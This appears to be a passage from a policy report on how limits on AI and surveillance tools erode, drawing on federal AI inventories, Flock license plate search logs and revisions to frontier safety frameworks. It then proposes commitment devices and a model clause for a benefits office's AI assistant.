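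FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports hardly any waivers among 28 agencies contacted around that deadline. The Department of Energy had one, for a document search tool that it did not class as high-impact. The low count is weak evidence that the limits held, because agencies had an easier way to avoid the requirements. They could relabel a use as not high-impact, which requires a written explanation but no yearly recertification. The Department of Energy did this for two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records system. The Department of Veterans Affairs moved four uses out of deployment, which also exempted them, although it completed the required entries for the remaining 90.

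Some of these changes were probably correct, since an office assistant is rarely used to decide anyone's rights. But a count of waivers alone would have missed them all. A better indicator would also count downgrades and long-running pilots, because pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt too. The inventory has a field for each pilot's start date, so outsiders could look for pilots that have run for a long time.

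Downgrades can already be partly measured. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 AI uses across two years of agency inventories. Agencies had kept 175 uses in the stricter category, downgraded 32 to a less strict one, and moved eight into the stricter category. The downgrades included nine law enforcement tools at the Justice Department. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI did not form "the principal basis" for a decision.

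That test was new, and harder to meet than the one in the Biden administration's rules, which covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of uses in the stricter category rose from 351 to 445, but their share of all uses fell from 16.5% to 12.3%. The share might have fallen because the test was narrower, or because agencies added many low-risk uses.

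In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) interpreted the test even more narrowly, though OMB's text hadn't changed. OMB presumes that AI used in federal hiring is high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that OPM advised agencies that AI for evaluating applicants generally isn't high-impact if an official "independently reviews supporting data" and the reasoning before adopting the result. OPM argued that overly cautious agencies were missing out on better hiring. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clear instructions but worried that a tool could strongly influence who gets a job without being subject to the safeguards.

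OPM published its reading and gave reasons, unlike the secret reinterpretation of "relevant" in the phone records program. But the exemption depends on officials really reviewing each applicant, and an agency that uses it no longer has to do the monitoring that might show whether they do. The agency could go years without learning how long its officials spend on each application.

The total number of uses is the least helpful figure in the inventory because, as with the FBI's searches under Section 702, a change in counting can look like a change in behavior. Agencies reported 3,611 uses for 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the increase at 105%, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts it at nearly 70%, because the two start from different totals for 2024. NASA went from 18 uses to 425,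 mostly by reporting research projects it had previously left out.

The inventory also has large gaps. It excludes the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national security systems, so it would not have covered the Pentagon's use of Claude. It has no fields for refusals, time per review or how long the agency would need to replace a system. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about safeguards. GAO, the congressional audit office, had already found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 early inventories.

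An inventory that lists no high-impact uses can also be misleading. The Small Business Administration listed none, but its inspector general concluded in September that the agency needed to classify such uses better (FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026)).

Secrecy has increased in at least one respect. OMB used to publish its inventory instructions online, but it did not do so for 2025, and FedScoop had to obtain them. Some AI use will also leave no lasting record, because the National Archives has exempted AI used for "personal convenience" from record-keeping rules, according to *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026). The exemption is reasonable for an employee who asks a chatbot to tidy up notes, but nobody can later check what else employees used AI for under it.

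Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) describes a Canadian directive on automated systems that make administrative decisions about citizens. Departments must explain the risks and benefits in detail from the moment they conceive of the use. This gives auditors a better baseline with which they can later compare the system's actual use.

### Policy trackers and usage reports

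Changes to AI companies' published policies are the easiest indicator for outsiders to follow. Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib*, a volunteer collection, checked 141 documents from 48 AI services twice a day from September 2023 until December 2025. Readers can use such a record to see which words were removed and when, even if the company calls the change a clarification.

ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory*, a newer tracker, covers 59 AI platforms and grades the changes it finds. It gave a "high" grade to an update that put a new company name on xAI's terms of service, but only a "medium" to one that restructured Anthropic's usage policy in November 2026. A reader would still have to compare the old and new texts to find out whether either company had weakened a limit. Public trackers also miss private contracts, such as those between AI companies and the Pentagon.

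AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, publish reports on how people use their models. These reports mostly sort conversations by subject, such as programming or health. They can show a broad shift in use, but not whether a particular customer still uses the model for its stated purpose, which the developer may not know. They also can't cover use on a classified network whose traffic the developer never sees.

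### What the license plate logs revealed

The best measured example comes from Flock Safety, the company whose license plate readers San Diego gave up in November. Its network lets a police department search the cameras of thousands of others. Officers have to enter a reason for every search. Each department can download two monthly logs, one of its own officers' searches and one of outsiders' searches of its cameras.

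In 2025, researchers obtained logs from the police department in Danville, Illinois, through a public records request and gave them to the technology news site 404 Media. The resulting article, *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows*, reported that local and state police around the country had made more than 4,000 searches for federal immigration authorities or with a possible immigration focus. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had no contract with Flock, the company behind the camera network. Officers had mentioned ICE in searches under both Biden and Trump, but they gave "immigration" as the reason only after Trump's inauguration in January 2025.

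Counting such searches takes some care. Suncoast Searchlight's *How we analyzed the Flock license plate reader data* (2025) describes how the Florida newsroom removed duplicates from the same Danville files, which held more than 4 million searches, and looked for words such as "immigration" and "ICE". It had to exclude "police" because it contains "ice". An outside journalist then repeated the analysis. The newsroom found that the Florida Highway Patrol used these terms far more than other agencies in the state, especially during an immigration crackdown that April.

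Immigration accounted for roughly one search in a thousand in the Danville logs. The proportion was similar at a school district in Alvin, Texas. Reader Supported News' *Local Police Aid ICE by Tapping School Cameras Amid Trump’s Immigration Crackdown* reports that police searched the district's eight cameras more than 733,000 times in about a month and gave immigration-related reasons for 620 of those searches. An alarm triggered when 1% of searches fell outside the permitted purpose would not have gone off in either place. Yet even one immigration search of Danville's cameras could be illegal, because Illinois law bars the use of license plate data to investigate immigration status.

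Federal agents were also searching some local cameras themselves. The University of Washington's Center for Human Rights requested records from 48 police agencies in Washington, a state that bars local police from using their resources for civil immigration enforcement. According to its report *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), at least eight agencies had shared their cameras directly with the Border Patrol at some point that year. The logs of at least ten others contained Border Patrol searches that the agencies had not explicitly authorized. These searches became more frequent from May and peaked in July and August. Agents gave "immigration" as the reason for some searches, crimes such as drug trafficking for others, and only "investigation" or "targeting" for others still.

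Departments could have noticed this at the time by reading their monthly logs. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, had stressed in June that customers should use these audits to check their sharing settings. But the city of Sedro-Woolley told the researchers it had no reports to release because it had never run any. Flock also hadn't told its customers about a trial that gave federal agents access. One department did not know it was sharing data with the border agency, according to 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide*.

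Flock restricted federal access soon after outsiders examined it. The Illinois secretary of state's office audited a sample of 12 police agencies and concluded that Flock lacked proper safeguards and that its leaders had been unaware of the trial, Wednesday Journal reports. The border agency's access had violated state law, according to The Record's *License-plate reader company pauses work with federal agencies after backlash*. On August 25, *Ensuring Local Compliance* (Langley, 2025) acknowledged the federal trials and admitted that some of the company's public statements had been inaccurate. Flock paused the trials and moved federal users into a separate category excluded from nationwide searches.

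One Illinois city switched off its Flock license plate cameras and ended its contract, according to ABC7 Chicago's *License plate reader company under investigation in Illinois speaks out*. Austin, Texas, and Syracuse, New York, were among the other cities that canceled or suspended their contracts. In Washington state, police in Kent, Auburn and Renton changed who had access to their cameras after the University of Washington's report (Kent Reporter's *Kent Police change access to Flock cameras after UW report*).

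The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, also used this kind of log to examine searches by the school police in Buford, Georgia. EFF found that more than half of the searches between January 2025 and March 2026 were to check whether pupils' families really lived in the district. In the first three months of 2026, the share was three quarters. The district defends this as a way to catch residency fraud. The practice looks like drift if Buford bought access to solve crimes, but not if it always meant to check addresses.

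The reason logged for a search can make a legitimate search look improper or an improper one look routine. Police in Davidson, North Carolina, told EFF that a search labeled "Employment Background" actually concerned a possible breach of a protective order. In New York, S.T.O.P.'s *Flock Favors* found patterns suggesting that police may have hidden immigration searches behind generic labels. Officers who know that reporters read the logs have a reason to be vague. Flock now provides a standard list of reasons, which makes the entries easier to count but doesn't stop officers from choosing the wrong reason.

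Some uses of the cameras never appear as searches. EFF reported in June 2026 that agencies across the country automatically compare passing cars with a federal list that targets immigrants on ICE's behalf. A camera can match a car to that list without an officer typing a reason, so a drop in immigration searches would not prove that immigration enforcement had stopped using the cameras.

The new use appeared in the logs only after it had begun. A change of leaders explains it at least as well as dependence does, since searches labeled "immigration" began after a president took office promising mass deportations.

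### A worked example

Suppose a state benefits office buys an AI assistant to summarize claimants' files. Staff who want to use it for anything else, such as looking for signs of fraud, must get a reviewer's approval, which is supposed to be given only in exceptional cases. The figures below are invented.

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 10,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
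| Out-of-purpose requests | 100 (1%) | 500 (2%) | 2,000 (4%) | 8,000 (8%) |
| Refused | 40 (40%) | 150 (30%) | 300 (15%) | 400 (5%) |
| Granted | 60 | 350 | 1,700 | 7,600 |

The number of refusals doesn't show whether the limit held or collapsed. It rose from 40 to 400, which would reassure a manager who saw no other figures, but it would have risen just as much if total use had grown tenfold and nothing else had changed. In that case, reviewers would have received 1,000 out-of-purpose requests in the fourth quarter and refused 40% of them, or 400. They would have granted the other 600, instead of the 7,600 they actually granted.

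Granted requests rose about 127-fold over the year. Growth in total use accounts for a factor of 10, the larger out-of-purpose share for a factor of 8, and the reviewers' greater leniency for a factor of about 1.6 (they went from granting 60% of requests to 95%). The office should expect total use to grow whenever a tool becomes popular, but the other two increases need an explanation.

Percentages can also mislead. The refusal rate might have fallen only because staff stopped sending in hopeless requests. To check, the office could remove the dates from the first quarter's 100 out-of-purpose requests and mix them in with new ones. If reviewers again refused about 40 of the old requests, the kind of requests staff send in must have changed. If they refused only five, the reviewers' standard would have changed.

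The office should decide what will trigger a review before it sees the figures, and should measure every quarter against the first. It might hold a review when the out-of-purpose share reaches twice its first-quarter level, which happens in the second quarter, when reviewers have granted only a few hundred such requests. It might also hold one when the refusal rate falls below half its first-quarter level, which happens in the third. If the office instead compared each quarter with the one before, it would not see the refusal rate fall by more than half until the fourth quarter, by which time it would have granted 9,710 out-of-purpose requests in a year.

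Refusal rates are unreliable when there are few cases. With five requests in a quarter, a single decision moves the rate by 20 percentage points, so the office might wait for at least 50 requests before using that trigger. For the gravest limits, though, a single breach should trigger an investigation. For example, an army that bans its AI systems from firing without human approval should investigate the first breach, however many times the systems have followed the rule. Some triggers need no statistics, such as a junior official gaining the power to approve exceptions or a regular report failing to appear.

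The assistant can stay on during a review. Someone outside the office that runs it could read a random sample of 100 granted requests and judge each against the original limit. If most were useful and harmless, the office could revise the limit openly. Otherwise, it would have caught the problem while staff could still easily do without the extra uses.

### Testing the indicators on past cases

Nobody has validated these indicators as predictors of norm erosion. They come mostly from cases where limits failed, so a test would also have to include cases where limits lasted.

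Researchers could collect, say, 100 limits of both kinds on surveillance tools or government software, and reconstruct the indicators from documents written before anyone knew the outcome. The people scoring the documents should not know how each case ended. The researchers could then choose their triggers using half the cases and test them on the other half.

Even a fairly good set of indicators would raise many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100 limits erode in a given year, and the indicators flag 80% of those and 20% of the rest. They would correctly flag 8 limits and wrongly flag 18, so fewer than a third of the alarms would be real. That error rate is acceptable if an alarm leads someone to read a sample of requests, but not if it leads to public accusations or an automatic shutdown.

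The Flock logs are a promising place to start because they cover many agencies. EFF obtained records of more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. A researcher could check whether agencies that gave vague reasons for searches in the first few months were more likely to break state limits later. The researcher would need a separate source to identify violations, such as immigration arrest records that mention license plate data, because a vague reason in the logs would hide a search that broke the limit.

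Together, the nine indicators should also predict broken limits better than a simpler forecast, such as one based only on whether new leaders have just taken office. If they don't, tracking them adds little. The simpler forecast would have done well in the Flock case.

Testing the indicators on institutions that already use them would be harder. If an alarm prompts a review that preserves the limit, the records will show an alarm followed by no erosion, just as they would after a false alarm. Staff may also learn to manipulate the indicators, for example by leaving a file open for ten minutes before approving it. Researchers could avoid the first problem by having some offices calculate the indicators without seeing the results for a year, though an office that suspected a serious breach could hardly agree to wait.

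## What makes a commitment hold

The benefits office in the last example could see its out-of-purpose requests grow every quarter and still do nothing. Spotting erosion helps only if the institution wants to keep its limit or has to. A *credible commitment* is a promise others can expect someone to keep, because breaking it would harm that person, be visible to others or be beyond that person's power.

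### Promises that stop being attractive

People can make a promise sincerely and later have good reasons to break it. Kydland and Prescott give the example of houses on a flood plain in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government prefers that nobody build there, so it announces that it will not pay for levees. But once people have built houses, protecting them becomes the better choice, and the builders know this in advance.

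Suppose living on the flood plain is worth 3 to the owners, levees would cost the public 5, and floods would cause 8 in damage to unprotected houses. Once the houses exist, the government compares 5 with 8 and builds the levees. The owners gain 3 and the public pays 5, so society is 2 worse off than if nobody had built. If the law had prohibited building there, the government would not have faced that choice.

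The government in this example makes the best decision it can each time, but it goes wrong because its later decision ignores how people's expectations of that decision shaped what they did earlier. Limits on use can have the same problem. Patients let a hospital store their scans partly because it promised not to share them. Once the hospital has the scans, sharing them may seem to have only benefits, and the patients can no longer refuse to hand them over.

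One way to make a commitment hold is to remove the option of breaking it later. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that giving up freedom can be a strength in bargaining. A negotiator whose board has forbidden a concession can refuse it more convincingly than one who is free to agree. Sánchez-Cuenca (1997), in *Institutional commitments and democracy*, points out that people can also keep the option but attach a penalty to it. For example, a dieter might authorize their employer to cut their pay by 5% for every kilo gained, whereas Hernán Cortés sank his boats so that neither he nor his men could retreat.

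The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle distinguished promises people keep because it suits them from those they keep because they cannot break them. Sánchez-Cuenca objects that a promise that suits everyone is not a commitment, since nobody needs to be bound to do what they already want. The distinction is still useful for limits on use because interests change. A supplier may refuse surveillance work while its customers would object, then accept it when a government becomes its largest customer.

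The philosopher Jon Elster helped popularize the comparison between constitutions and Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. He partly withdrew the comparison in *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster 2000), after a historian objected that in politics people try "only to bind others". Elster thinks this is too stark but close to the truth, and notes that Ulysses also constrained his rowers by putting wax in their ears. A city council that limits police cameras, for instance, is mainly binding the police. The police may never have accepted the limit, as in New Orleans, so it has to work without their goodwill.

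Rules are also weaker than physical restraints, because enough people can always agree to ignore them. Sánchez-Cuenca adds that whatever makes a rule hard to undo usually makes it hard to adopt. One way around this is a rule that is easier to adopt than to change, such as a constitution that a simple majority can approve but only a two-thirds majority can amend. Another is to adopt the rule before the temptation to break it arises. A seventeenth-century English king who knew that war would tempt him to seize his subjects' money could bind himself while the country was at peace. The best time to set limits on an AI tool is probably the trial period, when the institution can still manage without it.

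### Precise wording

Precise wording makes a limit harder to reinterpret and lets outsiders check whether it has been kept. In 2023 and 2024, 16 AI companies made eight voluntary pledges to the White House, many of them vague. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers, working separately, scored every company and disagreed on about a quarter of the answers, partly because the wording was ambiguous. Meta, for example, got credit for "protecting children" because it worked with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

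The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored lowest with 13%. A company with a low score may still have kept its pledges, because most of them did not require it to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify what would count as fulfilling them and require companies to report progress, for example after six months.

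The companies did best on promises that served their own interests. All 16 described what their models could do, which is also good advertising. Only two met the standard for sharing safety information with the government. Eleven scored zero on securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model, though some may have had good reasons to keep their security measures secret. Self-interest does not explain every result, because half the companies scored zero on the pledge to reward people who report flaws, even though companies benefit from publicizing such rewards.

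A precise limit is little help if the people it binds can change it. In 1985 the US Congress passed a law meant to eliminate the federal deficit by 1991 through automatic spending cuts, but the deficit in 1991 was $265 billion. Sánchez-Cuenca recounts that Congress exempted some crucial programs, changed the schedule in 1987 and repealed the law in 1990.

### Notice, reasons and outside approval

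A duty to announce and explain every change makes it harder to rewrite a limit quietly. Safety frameworks show why such a duty matters. In these documents, developers of the most advanced AI state how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced individual commitments through 12 revisions by seven developers and checked whether a reader could have learned of each change from the company's own account of the revision.

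About 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them out of the framework. If the 173 commitments the companies added also count as changes, just under half of all changes were weakenings. Companies that published an account of their changes failed to fully identify 64% of them. For just over half of those, they mentioned the general topic but not what had changed. Companies left 70% of weakenings unclear, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

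| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | New | Changes not fully identified in the company's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
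| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |

One of Google DeepMind's thresholds used to cover AI that sped up research and development substantially ("e.g. 2x") compared with 2020–2024. In the new version, the baseline is "historical rates". The company described this change as part of making its thresholds sharper. But if AI doubled the pace of research and people came to regard the faster pace as historical, AI might have to double it again, to four times the 2020–2024 rate, before it crossed the new threshold.

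Zhu's percentages are less certain than the overall pattern. Claude, whose maker is one of the companies in the study, did much of the initial coding, and no other person coded the changes independently of Zhu. When two other versions of Claude coded a sample, they judged 52% and 55% of the changes not fully identified, compared with 58% in Zhu's final codes. The omissions also do not prove that anyone meant to hide something, since people who summarize changes tend to describe the themes they had in mind and may overlook individual commitments. But that would not explain why weakenings were harder to find.

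A company can explain its main decision and still leave much out, as Anthropic did with version 3.0 of its safety framework. The company removed its promise to pause development unilaterally, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits it with giving extensive public reasons. But Zhu found that Anthropic's account did not fully identify 58 of the revision's 86 changes. For example, it omitted that the company had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

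Explaining a looser rule also does not make it safe. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that when one developer gave up "binary thresholds", the policy director of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, worried about a "frog-boiling effect" in which risk rises gradually.

Since January 2026, California has required large developers that materially change a framework to publish the new version within 30 days, with a justification. The European Union's code of practice requires companies that sign it to state how and why they changed their frameworks. In Zhu's sample, companies did not fully identify 60% of changes in the three revisions before the California law took effect and 67% in the five afterward. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect, but a company can justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed.

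Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment. A marked-up copy of the old text would also suffice. The marked-up copy of one Anthropic revision showed all five material changes, while the company's written summaries fully covered only three. But readers may struggle to find the important changes in a copy that also marks every change in punctuation.

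A company that gives notice can still change its own rules. An outside body can prevent that, but Sánchez-Cuenca warns that a body independent enough to be credible can also use its power against the people who created it. In 1934, Congress let the president lower tariffs because its own members found it hard to resist pressure from industry. To keep the president from using this power against it, Congress capped the reductions at 50%, required notice of planned agreements and made the authority expire after three years. An outside body can also have too little independence if leaders remove members who disagree with them, as the White House did with the privacy board.

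### Expiry dates

A *sunset clause* ends a legal power on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. This counters drift because the power's supporters have to win a vote to keep it, even if nobody has proposed abolishing it.

Sunset clauses seem more useful for renegotiating powers than for ending them. After the Second World War, Congress tended to shorten and narrow the president's tariff authority when it renewed it. When Congress extended Section 702 in 2024, it added restrictions on the FBI's searches. But it made no important changes either time it renewed the law behind the phone records program.

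The share of programs that end on their expiry dates is a poor measure of whether sunset clauses work, because a renewal can add real restrictions and an expiry can change very little. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but the government could keep collecting under existing orders. Lawmakers could prevent this by allowing collection to continue for only a few weeks after a lapse, though a sudden stop might do more harm. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could also bring Section 702 back permanently, which would remove the next opportunity to renegotiate it.

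### Audits and protected reporting

Independent audits help expose secret uses and reviews that have become a formality. A company's own auditors may not be enough. The paper on emergency preparedness in China cites research that supports internal audits of AI developers, but warns that the high cost of pausing development encourages superficial compliance. Outside auditors need access to records that managers have not selected for them.

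Employees often know about a problem before any auditor does, but protecting them from punishment does not ensure that anyone acts on their warnings. In the *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and Boeing cases, people raised concerns through the proper channels, and managers followed procedure in overruling them. Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies record safety objections, answer them in writing and pass them to someone outside the chain of managers who want to ship the product. A written answer shows who made the decision and why, which an auditor can check later, though it does not guarantee that the decision is good.

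They also propose that a company write down, before releasing a system, a plausible chain of decisions that could lead to disaster. This could get people to discuss risks they have learned to ignore because nothing has gone wrong. It could also become another form that everyone fills in the same way.

### Technical barriers and practiced withdrawal

A supplier can sometimes build a limit into the product. Users then can't get around the limit by reinterpreting it, because the product lacks the function they would need. The hospital's scan-reading software, for example, could run on the hospital's own computers without any way to send scans to the company.

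The supplier could instead keep a remote off switch, as Microsoft did with its cloud services. An off switch can stop misuse that nobody foresaw, but only after the supplier learns of it, and the buyer may worry about losing the whole service. The Pentagon worried about this with Claude, even though Anthropic could not switch off an installed model. Leaving out a function worries buyers less, but a customer with enough skill may rebuild the function, or buy it elsewhere and combine the two products.

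An institution can also make refusal cheaper by keeping an alternative ready. In the earlier worked example, a backup program made refusing the supplier's request cheaper than agreeing to it and left the hospital 1 better off, so the hospital should pay at most 1 for the backup if it considers that request alone. But the backup would also help with later requests, ordinary breakdowns and the supplier's possible bankruptcy.

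The hospital should test the backup during its yearly trial without the software, because an untested backup may fail when staff need it. But if managers always choose the quietest days and announce them months ahead, the trial will make giving up the software look easier than it is.

### Joint limits and competition law

Alternatives give bargaining power to whichever side has them, and that side may oppose the limit. The Pentagon got around Anthropic's two limits by turning to other suppliers. If every capable supplier had insisted on those limits, the Pentagon would have had much less to gain by switching.

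American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so competitors that jointly refused to sell AI for certain uses might be accused of organizing a boycott. Good intentions are not a complete defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe work. The companies would face less legal risk if each set its own limits, or if they lobbied together for a law that applied to all of them.

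Industry groups may help companies keep their promises. In the study of the White House pledges, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes guidance on AI safety, scored 74% on average, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. But the members included the largest developers, which had more staff and may have taken the pledges more seriously from the start.

The same pledge can also suit some signatories badly. Several companies that mostly do not develop models promised to protect the weights of unreleased models. Wang and colleagues recommend pledges tailored to each kind of company. Even if a joint limit is well designed, one capable supplier that refuses to sign may be enough to undermine it, because the buyer can use that supplier instead.

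### Putting limits on military AI into law

A law can bind suppliers who would never sign a voluntary agreement, and it stays in force after the leaders who wanted it leave office. American drone rules were not set in law, and Just Security correctly warned in 2022 that the next administration could roll back Biden's.

In 2026, Congress was considering limits on military AI as part of the annual defense bill. Pentagon policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but has never clearly defined those levels. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft keeps the phrase and adds requirements that an inspector could check, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). People would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. Systems would have to record how they selected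 targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026).

The draft would also prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. That wording is much harder to reinterpret than "appropriate" judgment, though it would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill would have banned. The draft is less specific about surveillance within the United States than other Democratic senators' proposals are, so it would leave open much of what Anthropic and the Pentagon were fighting about in court.

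Enforcement could also be a problem because the draft gives an important role in testing these systems to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two thirds. The Pentagon's civilian harm center lost most of its staff even though the law still required the center to exist. Congress would have to fund the testing office every year for the new limits to have much effect.

These provisions were not yet law in the fall. When Cooper and Burke (2026) described the bill in mid-October in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, the full House had passed a version, but the Senate's had only passed committee. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still called for robust limits in the final bill.

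### Room for justified change

Limits that are hard to change can block good changes as well as bad ones. Economists have studied this problem in government budgets, where a strict rule restrains overspending but may prevent a sensible response to a crisis. Halac and Yared (2014) note that no rule can cover every contingency, so some discretion may be best. In San Diego, for example, streetlight video helped a murder suspect, a use that a strict traffic-only limit would have prevented.

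This is a strong objection to limits that nobody can change, but most of the tools above only make it harder to change a limit secretly, hastily or alone. If San Diego had held an open vote, it might have reached much the same policy a few months later.

An institution may gain power by accepting firm limits. Posner and Vermeule argue that when people fear a government will abuse its authority, they withhold powers they would otherwise want it to have. For instance, a council that distrusts its police might approve cameras only if the police cannot change the rules for using them.

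Open procedures are too slow for some emergencies. Temporary exceptions can allow for these, but exceptions were also how the drone rules came to cover less and less. Exceptions are safer if they end automatically and the officials who granted them cannot renew them. Some urgent and justified uses will still end too early. This is easier to accept when a wrongly permitted use would do irreversible harm, so a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons should be much harder to change than a rule about summarizing files.

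### A sample clause

The benefits office could use either of these drafts for its AI assistant. Each column is a complete clause when read from top to bottom.

| Weak draft | Strong draft | Why the difference matters |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant is intended primarily to summarize claimants' files. | Staff may use the assistant only to summarize the file of a claimant whose case they are handling. | "Intended primarily" leaves room for any number of secondary uses. |
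| Staff should avoid inappropriate uses, for example fraud detection. | Staff must not use it for anything else, including detecting fraud, ranking claimants and comparing files. This also applies to functions added later. | "Should" sounds like advice, and people can reinterpret "inappropriate". The last sentence covers improvements to the software. |
| The supplier will support responsible use. | The supplier must deliver the assistant without any function for searching across files. | Staff cannot misuse a function they do not have, and the office need not fear an off switch. |
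| Managers may approve other uses where necessary. | The state benefits commissioner may approve one named use for up to 90 days, in writing and before it begins. The commissioner may not approve the same use twice. | Exceptions cannot pass to junior managers, start before approval or become permanent through renewals. |
| Staff will maintain appropriate human oversight. | Before refusing a claim, a caseworker must read the original file and write down the reasons for the refusal. | An auditor can check whether the caseworker did this. |
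| The office will monitor compliance. | Every quarter, the state auditor must check 100 random uses and publish the results. If the share of breaches is twice that of the first quarter, the office must hold a public review. Nobody may punish an employee for reporting a suspected breach. | The office does not judge itself, and it cannot decide after seeing the figures that they are acceptable. |
| The office may update this policy from time to time. | Only the legislature's oversight committee may change this clause. It must first publish a marked-up text, a list of what each change strengthens or weakens, and its reasons, and then allow 60 days for comments. | The office cannot loosen its own limit, and readers do not have to search for the changes. |
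| The office will review this policy regularly. | Permission to use the assistant ends after two years unless the committee renews it. The prohibitions do not expire. | If the whole clause expired, the office might keep the assistant and lose the limits. |
| The office will prepare for interruptions. | On two ordinary working days each year, the office must process claims without the assistant and publish how many it completes. | The office keeps the skills it would need to give up the assistant, and learns what that would cost. |

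Suppose staff discover that the assistant is good at finding claimants who are paid less than the law entitles them to. Under the weak draft, a manager could approve this use the same afternoon, and a month later could approve searching for people who are paid too much. Under the strong draft, the commissioner could approve a 90-day trial of the search for underpayments while the committee considered a permanent change. If the committee hadn't decided within 90 days, the search would have to stop, and some claimants would wait longer for money they were owed.
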